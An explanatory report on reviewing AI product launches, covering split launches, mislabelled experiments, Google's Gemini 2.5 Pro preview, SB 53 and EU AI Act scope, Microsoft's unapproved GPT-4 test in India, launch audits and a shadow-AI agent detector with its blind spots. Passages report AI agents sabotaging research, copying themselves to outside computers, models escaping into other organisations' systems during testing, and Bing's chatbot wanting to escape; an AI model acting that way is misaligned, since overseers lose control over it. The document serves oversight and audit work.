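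Wexcombe's counting rule could read: "Before each launch, count it together with all related changes since the last full review. If the total reaches a threshold, the whole set needs full review." The rule applies whatever the team's motive, and its only consequence is a review. Wexcombe should discipline someone for splitting a launch only if there is evidence that they meant to avoid review, such as a plan for one launch that the team divided after learning how long review would take.

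The hard part is deciding which launches are related. Changes to the same product should count together if they can interact, as reading an inbox and sending mail can, or if they are parts of one plan. The ten country launches from the first section are one plan, so although each reaches 0.8% of users, they should count as reaching 8%. Scope officers can search the past 90 days for launches that share a design document or an announcement, and for code that does nothing useful by itself. They should search by product rather than by team, because a plan can be divided among teams as well as over time. When they find a match, they should compare the two launches before deciding whether to count them together.

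### Six changes of 2 points

Suppose a Wexcombe team releases six changes to a model within 90 days, and each raises the model's test score by 2 points. None would need full review by itself. Under the counting rule, the first two changes bring the total to 4 points. The third would bring it to 6, so it waits for review. Reviewers examine the model with all three changes on, including the two that customers already have, and can require the team to withdraw those two. After approval, the total returns to zero. The fourth and fifth changes bring it back to 4, and the sixth needs another review.

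Two full reviews would take 30 of the roughly 65 working days in the quarter. A team that knows all six changes are coming can instead ask for one review of the whole plan. Reviewers can't test changes that nobody has built yet, so their approval would have to set limits, such as a total gain of 12 points and no new ability to act without confirmation. A short check before each release would then confirm that the model is still within those limits.

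Adding up the gains only approximates the total gain. If the six changes improve the same skills, the model may end up 7 points ahead instead of 12, and if one change makes another more useful, the gain may exceed 12. Testing the current model directly against the last fully reviewed version avoids this problem and is more precise. If each measured gain has an independent error of about 1 point, the sum of six has an error of about 2.4 points, while a direct comparison has an error of about 1.

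A rule that counted only the past 90 days would also catch these six changes, but it would miss slower growth. A team that released a 2-point change every 46 days would never have more than 4 points in the window, yet the model would gain 16 points in a year. Counting all changes since the last full review would catch this slower growth.

The total doesn't show whether the team split the launch on purpose. Teams often improve a model gradually, and a team that built each change after releasing the previous one has a good explanation for the separate launches. If all six changes were ready on the same day and the original plan described a single upgrade, the auditor should ask why the team released them separately.

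Frequent model updates are normal at AI companies. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, often combining many small adjustments in one update. The company published descriptions of its safety testing only for big launches. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Wexcombe can't fully review 400 launches a year, but it can test the combined effect of the small ones.

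Thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, also need to count related training together. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Otherwise a developer could stop a run just below the threshold and continue it as a separate project, though the rule isn't evidence that any developer had done so. A compute threshold doesn't cover changes that need no training, such as giving an existing model access to email.

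### Small releases are good engineering

Engineers can object that an aggregation rule penalizes them for releasing changes in small pieces, which is good practice. When a small release fails, the fault is easier to find and there is less to undo. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in live systems and recommends rolling changes out gradually, detecting problems quickly and being able to reverse changes safely. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it, and the full reversal took about 24 hours. A rule that made teams hold their changes for one large release would lose these advantages.

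Wexcombe can avoid this by reviewing the full launch once and letting the team release it in stages. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a simplified process for common kinds of launch, such as bringing a product to a new country. The email team could get one full review covering all ten countries, then use a similar process for each. A gradual rollout can look the same from outside as a split launch, but its reviewers know from the start how far the team intends to go.

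Easy reversal is also a weaker argument for some products than for others. Wexcombe can switch off automatic sending in minutes, but it can't recall the emails the assistant has already sent. If a launch can do irreversible harm, its review has to come before the first small step.

A more serious problem is that the rule may combine too many launches. Almost every Wexcombe launch changes the same assistant. If all these launches counted as related, their total would pass 5 points at least every ten days, which is less time than a full review takes. Scope officers should be able to separate changes that don't affect each other, such as a new spelling checker and automatic sending, as long as they write down why. They should also record whether each combined review found a problem that separate reviews would have missed. If 20 combined reviews in a row find no such problem, the company's definition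 of "related" is probably too broad.

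## Telling real experiments from launches labelled as experiments

A team can also get lighter review by calling its launch a test. Companies have good reasons to review tests lightly. A test reaches few people for a short time, so it usually does less harm if it goes wrong. Reviewers also need evidence that only a test can provide, such as how often the email assistant sends something its user wouldn't have sent. And many tests never become products. Suppose Wexcombe's teams run 30 tests a quarter and turn six of them into products. If all 30 went through full review, teams would wait a total of 450 working days, 360 of them for ideas the company then dropped. A two-day check of every test, followed by full review of the six products, would take 150 days.

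This saving is only worthwhile if the tests stay small and the six products get full review. Otherwise, a product labelled as an experiment can launch after only a two-day check. Even a small test can affect real people, so reviewers still have to approve it. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without this approval.

### What a real experiment needs

A real experiment has a question to answer, a cap on exposure, an end date, a way to reverse it, and a full review before it becomes a product. A scope officer can check for all of these before the test starts.

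The team should ask a question that could have a disappointing answer. "How do customers feel about automatic sending?" fits any result. "Does the assistant send an unwanted email more than once in 1,000?" is better, and it also lets the team work out how big the test has to be. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no unwanted emails in 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 3,000 clean emails would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. If each user has the assistant send five emails a day, 300 users produce that many in two working days. One user's emails tend to resemble each other, so the team might want more users or a couple of weeks, but it doesn't need a year.

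The cap should count everyone who has ever been in the test, because a test that moves to a different 0.9% of users each month reaches 10.8% of them in a year. The cap should also limit what the system does, because people who receive the assistant's emails are exposed to it without being in the test.

On the end date, the software should switch the feature off unless someone outside the team has renewed the test. A long test can still be a real experiment. Companies sometimes keep a small group of users on an old version for a year to measure slow effects, and they decide in advance when to stop.

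To check that a test is reversible, the officer asks what would remain after the team switched it off. Here the sent emails would remain, so the assistant could write only drafts, while the team counts how often users rewrite or delete them. Some users will approve drafts without reading them, but others would catch many of the bad emails before anyone received them.

The last requirement is the easiest to forget, because a successful test makes a product look finished. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, addresses this in its published *AI Section Product Development Flow*. Anyone can build a prototype, but each one starts with a stated question and a named person who ends the test once the question is answered. A usability test, for example, ends when the team has a clear yes or no on whether the interaction works. Exploratory prototypes skip the design meeting required for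 planned features, but a prototype that becomes a planned feature has to go through it.

GitLab also distinguishes a validated idea from code that is ready to release. Teams can't release a mock-up built outside the company's codebase, and have to rebuild it as a real feature before a broad rollout. They can release a prototype built inside the codebase as it is, but only if it meets the normal requirements for tests, coding conventions and security review.

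Wexcombe could copy most of this, though GitLab wrote the rule mainly to get good features out quickly. The rule has no cap on exposure and no calendar end date, so a test that stays inconclusive could run indefinitely. Each GitLab team also decides which of its changes are low-risk enough to skip the design meeting. That is reasonable for design, but teams shouldn't write their own exemptions from safety review.

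### A "test" with no end date

Suppose Wexcombe has a million users and the email team files its feature as "auto-reply test, 0.9% of users". The form gives no end date. The scope officer compares it with the five requirements.

| Requirement | What the form shows | The officer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Learn how customers use automatic sending" | No result would make the team stop |
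| Cap | 9,000 users at a time | No limit on emails, which could reach 45,000 a day |
| End date | None | Missing |
| Reversal | The team can switch the feature off | Sent emails can't be recalled |
| Full review before release | "To be decided" | Nothing would ever start the review |

The officer should rule that this is a small product rather than an experiment. The test needed 3,000 emails in total, but the assistant would send about 2.9 million in a quarter of 65 working days. If one in 1,000 were unwanted, that would be about 2,900 unwanted emails. Giving the assistant to 0.9% of users for a year also produces as many days of use as giving it to 20% of users for 16 days.

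The feature is still below Wexcombe's 1% threshold, which doesn't account for time. The company therefore needs another rule that counts a launch without an end date at the largest share of users the team plans to reach. Under that rule, this feature needs full review now because the team plans to reach 20% of users.

The team can avoid the wait by turning its launch into a real test, limited to 300 users, two weeks and drafts only, with a stated failure rate at which the team will stop and a date for the full review if the results are good. The officer should offer this without assuming bad faith, because people often forget end dates. Repeated renewals are a stronger warning sign than a missing end date. If the team has extended the test three times and can't produce an analysis of the results, it probably isn't running the test to learn anything.

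### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a public dispute about what "experimental" means. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to everyone for free on March 25, 2025, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI is an activist group that campaigned against Google over this release, but news reports match the outline of its timeline. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model.

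On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

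Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after the release. By then it was calling the model a "preview", though PauseAI describes the preview and the original release as essentially the same. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On April 28 Google added a statement to the card that outside testers had taken part, but didn't name them. It seems to have published a longer report in late June.

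On August 29, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The lawmakers asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo safety checks by outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute.

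The dispute was therefore about publication. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that the model card might be late because Google hadn't finished its safety testing, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google's statements fit the second explanation better, but nobody outside the company could check in early April because the evidence would have been in the unpublished card. The public record doesn't show that the model avoided an internal review, so this isn't a proven case of evasion.

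Google's preview is a good example of an ambiguous label, though. "Experimental" can mean that a model is unfinished or that few people can use it, and only limited use reduces the risk. Google restricted what users could do with the preview, but it was also making the model widely available to American college students. A reviewer who sees the word on a form should ask which meaning the team intends, because an unfinished model with many users needs more review than a finished one.

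### How California defines "deploy"

SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, goes further than the UK lawmakers asked, because its reporting duty can apply before a model is public. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

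The definition has no separate category for previews, but it has an exception for giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This plainly covers a security firm that a developer hires to attack an unreleased model. A company might try to stretch the exception to a free public preview by arguing that users' feedback helps to evaluate the model. That argument seems weak if the company also advertises the preview as its best product, but the law doesn't define "primary purpose". The law also leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

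If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used enough computing power to count as a frontier model, Google would probably have had to publish its report by March 25 rather than April 16. At least one preview has since come with a report. OpenAI published a system card for its GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026, though without the disputed risk tiers.

Use by a company's own staff isn't deployment under SB 53, since no third party is involved. But large developers' frameworks must still cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries aren't public.

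### Risks before release

Limiting the number of users doesn't reduce risks that can arise without any users. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), argued that testing just before release makes sense for a product like a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent could also pursue goals its developers never intended, possibly during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

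METR also pointed out that some of these risks are hard to reverse. A company can stop using a model internally, but someone can still steal the trained model as long as the company keeps it. METR recommended that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted stronger security, monitoring of internal use, and more disclosure about models the public can't use yet. It still considered testing before release necessary.

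METR's argument is strongest for the most capable models. Few people would want to steal Wexcombe's email feature, and a prototype that runs on made-up emails can't harm anyone's real correspondence. If companies applied the argument equally to every prototype, they would lose the benefits of lighter review for little gain in safety. The risk of an internal test depends on what the system can do and what it can reach, and a scope officer can ask about both on the test's form.

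### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal testing?

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists prototyping before release among the activities the Act doesn't regulate.

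Both exemptions may be narrower than they look. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, examined them in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", so an assistant that employees rely on at work could be in service even if no customer ever sees it. Article 2(8) would then exempt the assistant only until employees start using it. Article 2(6) would exempt only systems whose sole purpose is science, which the Act distinguishes from "product-oriented" research.

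The Act doesn't define scientific research or product research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from the EU's law on chemicals. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can go up to full-scale production. By analogy, deliberately training a flaw into a model to study it would be science, and using chips more efficiently to train the next model would be product development. Pistillo admits the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product.

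An objection based on the Act's wording is harder to answer: the scope clause for general-purpose models mentions only "placing on the market", which seems to leave out a model that the company never releases. Pistillo replies that Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This reply may not be enough, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

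The question became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models had got into other organisations' systems during internal testing (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked providers how secure the environments in which their models run are.

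Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can go further. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both spoke to Euronews, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces their remarks.

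The Commission also told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks over a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with training. This is compatible with the official's answer if the Act's duties apply during development only for models that the Act covers. For a model that it never releases, the company might then have no such duties until something goes wrong. By December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and it could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

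The official's position makes sense for a regulator, which often has to act after the harm, but it wouldn't work as a trigger for a company's own review, because nobody knows at the start of a test whether the model will escape. Wexcombe should give an internal test lighter review only if the system can't reach anything outside the test environment, and someone other than the team running the test should check this.

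The Act has a partial precedent for such a rule. Its exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary tests outside the laboratory that involve human participants and need prior approval. That wording fits a planned trial much better than an accidental escape. The article adds that the Act gives no general definition of "real-world conditions", so the boundary is unclear even for planned trials.

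### When strict classification has a cost

Stricter classification can delay useful, low-risk work, as a project in American hospitals shows. In medicine, the incentive is the opposite of the one for AI product teams, because calling work research brings more review. An ethics board has to examine it, and patients may have to give consent. Work that a hospital does only to improve its own care often needs neither step.

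Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and hospitals across Michigan set out to reduce infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. They promoted five practices that experts already recommended, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, and used a checklist to make sure staff followed them. In 2006 Pronovost and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the average infection rate across 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

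Johns Hopkins had decided that the project didn't need full ethics review. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded in 2007 that the decision was wrong, because the project was research on human subjects. The office had a good case under the wording of the rules, which define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The team had collected data from many hospitals and published what it learned.

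The consequences were out of proportion to the risk. That December, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande reported in the New York Times that Johns Hopkins had to halt the programme in Michigan and its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. In February 2008, after public criticism, the office said that hospitals could go on using the checklist to improve care. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of consent. Going through that faster review at the start would have taken the researchers little effort.

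The dispute was about which category the project belonged to, but it would have been more useful to ask how much review it needed. Wexcombe's scope officers can make the same mistake with the five requirements. Suppose another team is testing larger text on 0.9% of users and has forgotten to set an end date, leaving the same gap in its form as in the email team's. Because the worst likely outcome is an ugly screen, the officer should ask for a date and let the test continue in the meantime.

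## Finding work that reviewers were never told about

Scope officers can correct a misleading form or an undeserved experiment label, but only if a team files something. In non-consultation, there is no form to compare with the product, so Wexcombe's privacy lawyers would need another way to find out about the team's new email supplier.

### What AI ethics staff reported in 2023

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Four of them described product teams that decided ethical questions themselves without consulting the ethics team. One, a product manager, said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard to plan fixes that take a long time. Three said that product teams didn't always invest in ways to test a system during development. One of those three couldn't get a version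 that behaved like the one customers used, and could audit the product properly only by writing scripts to scrape data from it.

Some of these are the same people, so six of the 26 reported at least one of the three problems. This doesn't show how common the problems were, because the interviewer adapted the questions to each person and the other 20 may have seen the same things without mentioning them. The paper also doesn't show which interviewees shared an employer, so several of the six could be describing one company. Product teams didn't get to give their side. The interviews took place before OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety frameworks, and are best read as historical evidence that reviewers sometimes aren't consulted.

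The interviewees attributed some cases to organisational dysfunction. In others, product teams resented ethics staff who tried to "[tell] us what's right on our platform" and believed that they knew their own systems best. Some of the product teams' fixes missed the root of the problem, and the ethics staff sometimes had to redo the work completely, even though the product teams may well have known their systems best.

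Sixteen of the 26 interviewees talked about building relationships with product teams to learn their plans. One researcher relied on "essentially folk knowledge" to learn which systems to audit. This is better than nothing, but a friendly team is more likely to mention its next launch than a team that expects trouble, so reviewers who rely on friendships will tend to miss the launches they most need to see. Eight interviewees had worked on tracking their companies' models more systematically. Four of them had found incomplete records, or models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left.

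Newer figures suggest that company inventories still have large gaps. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor that examined the computing environments of nearly 10,000 software developers. About half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives an AI model access to other tools or data, and the vendor found such servers missing from central inventories. The vendor also reports that security staff see roughly a third of the AI their organisation uses. A vendor has an interest in making the gap look large, though, and these figures concern tools on employees' machines rather than product launches.

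### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. The two companies' joint deployment safety board had not evaluated it. The fullest account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation.

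OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test through any formal channel. Altman didn't mention it at a board meeting, and someone told the director Tasha McCauley about it afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, though she was speaking about his leadership in general.

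Accounts differ on who was responsible. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leadership wasn't told at the time. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises an article by Keach Hagey and writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test without the safety board's approval. This conflicts with Madhyamam's summary, because Altman can't have allowed the test if the leadership didn't know about it. Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of Altman, and a summary of Hagey's book, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, makes only the narrower claim that Altman failed to tell the directors. None of these accounts mentions an openly recorded decision to launch, so nothing in them suggests an override.

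Microsoft's statements were also inconsistent. In February 2023, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That could be true of 2020, but it doesn't cover 2022. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft eventually confirmed that they had.

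While the test was going on, anyone could have found a trace of it on Microsoft's public support forum. On November 23, 2022, someone posted a complaint there titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the complaint closely resembled what users described after the new Bing's public preview began in February 2023. That month, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine, and Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had "raced to reassure the public". A reviewer who read the complaint in November would have had more than two months' warning before the preview.

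Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that the risk from the test was small but that the precedent mattered. Mowshowitz thinks the harm was larger, because text about the chatbot's behaviour has since entered the training data of other models. That argument applies better to the public preview, which produced the famous conversations and would presumably have happened without the test. Campbell's point about precedent holds even if the risk was small. Somebody has to judge before launch whether a risk is small, and if a company lets teams skip review whenever things turn out fine, teams will reasonably expect to skip it again.

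The case also shows that a company's own records may not include every launch, because a partner can launch the company's model on the partner's own computers, where none of the company's employees see the release. A contract can give the joint reviewers both access to the partner's release records and a right to approve launches.

### Matching launches to review records

OpenAI's directors learned of the test only because someone mentioned it to McCauley. A company can find unreviewed launches more reliably by listing its launches from records that teams keep for other purposes, such as release logs and payment records, and checking which ones have no review. Teams are less likely to leave these records blank than a review form, because engineers need release logs to undo faulty releases and suppliers need to be paid.

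| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release logs | New code on live systems | Features that a team turns on later, in code it has already installed |
| Feature switches | Who turned on what, when, and for how many users | Changes inside a supplier's or partner's systems |
| Computing bills and supplier invoices | New models, heavier use, new recipients of data | Cheap launches, and costs that several projects share |
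| Public announcements, help pages and complaints | What customers have been promised or have met | Internal tools and quiet tests |

An auditor would find Wexcombe's new email supplier by checking invoices, since the supplier will bill for its service. The release log might contain only a line about a changed mail service, which an auditor could easily miss.

The auditor needs direct access to these records. If a team exports its own release log for the audit, it can leave things out, and the log becomes another form that the team fills in for the reviewers. The rest of the procedure could go like this:

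1. Choose a period and merge the entries that belong to one launch. A single feature may appear in the release log eleven times.
2. Decide which launches met a trigger, using what each one did. The team's scope form can't settle this, because it may be wrong or missing.
3. Look for a review of each launch that met a trigger. Match by function and date rather than by name, and check that the review covered the version that users got.
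4. Draw a random sample of the launches without a match, and ask each team an open question, such as "Who looked at this before it went out?"

Some teams will have an innocent explanation. The review may have happened under an old project name, or an authorised leader may have recorded an override that nobody filed with the reviews. If a team claims that someone exempted the launch, the auditor should ask that person, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI. If nobody told the reviewers, the auditor should find out whether the team knew it had to. A new manager who had never heard of the privacy review needs a different response from one who told colleagues not to involve the lawyers.

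The sample should be random because auditors who check only the launches that look suspicious can't tell how common the problem is. Suppose a large company has 180 launches without a match and draws 30. If 12 of the 30 needed a review but never got one, the best estimate for all 180 is 72, though the true number could plausibly be from about 45 to 100. The auditor can also examine the launches that look most dangerous, but should leave these extra checks out of the estimate. Wexcombe is small enough to check every unmatched launch.

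### Estimating the launches that nobody has found

Even a careful search will miss some launches. An auditor can estimate how many by compiling a second list of launches and checking how many of them also appear on the first. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carry marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

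Suppose Wexcombe's auditor looks at the first eight months of a year. One list, from computing bills and invoices, finds 80 launches that met a trigger. Another, from announcements and customer complaints, finds 50, and 40 launches are on both. The first list therefore caught 40 of the 50 launches on the second, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all launches, the 80 on it are 80% of the total, which makes the total 100. The general formula is

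total = (launches on list A × launches on list B) / launches on both = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

The auditor has seen 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different launches, so an estimated 10 remain unseen.

Now suppose 72 of the 90 launches have review records. The coverage rate is then between 72% (72 / 100), if none of the 10 unseen launches were reviewed, and 82% (82 / 100), if all of them were. Reporting 80% (72 / 90) would assume that the unseen launches were reviewed as often as the others. The auditor can narrow the range by searching the review records for launches on neither list. If the records are complete and contain no such launches, none of the unseen ones were reviewed, and the coverage rate is 72%.

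The total of 100 is uncertain. With lists this size, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 90, the number of launches already seen, to about 110. If the total were 110 and none of the unseen launches had been reviewed, coverage would be 65%.

Deliberate hiding is a more serious problem, because it makes the estimate of the total too low. The formula assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make a launch more likely to be missing from the other, but a team that wants to avoid notice will try to stay off both. It might charge its computing costs to an older project and also ask the marketing staff not to announce anything. Suppose there are 20 such launches in addition to the 100. They appear on neither list, so the auditor still counts 80, 50 and 40 and estimates 100, but the true total is 120 and coverage may be only 60%. The estimate includes only launches that could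 have turned up on the lists, which probably leaves out the best-hidden ones.

Two lists can also miss the same launches without anyone hiding anything. Release logs and feature switches may both come from one deployment system, in which case neither will show launches by a team that works outside it. The example pairs bills with announcements because different people keep them for different reasons.

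Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If five launches appear on both lists under different names and the auditor misses the matches, the overlap falls from 40 to 35 and the estimate rises to 114. The auditor would then count 95 different launches and conclude that 19 were unseen, instead of 10. The auditor should check the matches by hand before reporting the result to the board. The estimate will also be too high if the lists cover different kinds of launch, such as internal tools on one and customer features on the other, because they will overlap too little.

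A third list provides a partial check. Suppose the security staff noticed 20 launches that met a trigger while they were investigating something else. If the estimate of 100 is right, about 18 of the 20 should be among the 90 already seen. If only 15 are, the total is probably closer to 120. Twenty launches are too few for a precise answer, but a shortfall like this is a reason to search harder. Tips from staff can also help, if the company protects the people who give them.

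### A detector for unapproved AI agents

Launch records are little help in finding shadow AI, because an employee can start using an unapproved agent without releasing anything. Surveys find that many employees use AI at work without admitting it. An agent can do more than a chatbot because it can run commands and change files with all of its user's permissions. Canale and Soulis built a program to find such agents on Windows computers and published its code.

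Agents are hard to detect because their behaviour looks ordinary. An agent connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software updates. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that looks only at the pattern of connections and commands can't tell the two apart, so it must also identify the service.

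Their program therefore combines several kinds of evidence. It checks which running programs are connected to a known AI service and whether those programs have also opened a command line. It then checks settings files, installed software and Windows' record of programs that have been run. It looks for matches in a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It scans once an hour and doesn't read the content of anyone's work. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it, but doesn't block the agent.

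Canale and Soulis tested the program five times on one computer, using 12 agents they had built for the test, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simpler detectors that used only behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The program flagged none of the twins and found each of the 12 agents in most runs. A scan took about 0.15 seconds.

Timing is its main weakness. Some AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the program can identify them only while Windows still stores the name it looked up, which it does for one to five minutes. A single scan caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans in a working day would miss such an agent only 4% of the time. But the scans may not be independent. Scans on the hour could repeatedly miss an agent that runs for five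 minutes at half past every hour. The program also misses agents that run only briefly, agents in a Linux environment inside Windows, and connections through an intermediary it doesn't recognize. It can't find agents that run entirely on a cloud company's computers, because they leave nothing on the laptop.

A test with 12 home-made agents can show where a method fails, but not how many real agents it would find in a company. Canale and Soulis call their test too small to rank detectors. Wexcombe could use such a detector to look for unapproved agents, but shouldn't take a report that lists no agents as evidence that there are none.

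Canale and Soulis also give a reason to look early. Agents write scripts and set up other tools that nobody has approved, and some of these tools are agents that can do the same. In Canale and Soulis's mathematical model, the number of tools grows exponentially once they multiply faster than the company retires them. For instance, if the tools produce 10% more each month and the company retires 5%, 100 tools become about 180 after a year. The model shows that a company should measure both rates, but Canale and Soulis don't claim to have measured them.

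### When more monitoring backfires

A factory experiment suggests that watching everything staff do, to catch what an hourly scan misses, can backfire. *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), by Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School, describes the experiment, which took place at a mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every production line across an open floor. Researchers who took jobs on the lines found that workers had worked out faster ways to do their tasks but went back to the official method whenever a manager came near, because hiding a better method was less trouble than explaining it. When Bernstein had curtains put up around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%.

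Product teams could react similarly to close observation. If reviewers read every planning document and chat, engineers may move their frank discussions to private phones, and reviewers would then know less. Teams might also stop trying out rough ideas that would look bad to an outsider.

The comparison is limited because the phone workers were hiding improvements, and anyone could count the finished phones. A team that hides a launch may be hiding something harmful, which no count of its output would reveal. But the factory kept measuring the output of the curtained lines, which is closer to matching launch lists than to reading chats. Reviewers can check release logs and invoices to see what a team has put into use, without watching the engineers at work.

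When a system could do damage before release, a company can monitor what the system can access instead of what its developers do. Wexcombe could leave a team alone while its prototype runs on made-up emails in a closed test environment, and have the software alert a scope officer the first time any prototype requests access to a real customer's mailbox.

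## Do strict rules drive work into hiding? Evidence from shadow IT

Strict rules lead some people to hide what they would otherwise do openly, but the same rules may lead others to stop, and most surveys can't show which group is larger. Most of the evidence comes from shadow IT, the unapproved technology that people use for work, because companies publish little about launches that avoided review. This evidence only partly supports the objection that reviewers often hear when they propose stricter rules, which is that teams will respond by hiding their work.

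### How a university came to depend on a shadow system

*Shadow Systems* (Behrens, 2009) traces the history of Webfuse, a system that an academic created in 1996 to help one faculty at Central Queensland University in Australia run its courses. The paper draws on documents and 17 interviews with users, developers and managers at the university, which was Behrens's own.

At the end of each term, staff had to upload students' results to the university's central system. They then checked the long reports it produced for errors, line by line, and some courses had 2,000 results. Help was slow to arrive, and a manager responsible for the central system admitted that a response could take "weeks, months, years and sometimes never". When an administrator mentioned the problem to a Webfuse developer, the developer added a function that handled the upload, and one academic said the job now took two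 clicks.

Staff soon came to rely on Webfuse. In August 2003 senior managers heard that it was showing inaccurate information and ordered parts of it shut down, although many people needed those parts to manage their courses. Senior academics protested, the accusation turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the managers withdrew the order.

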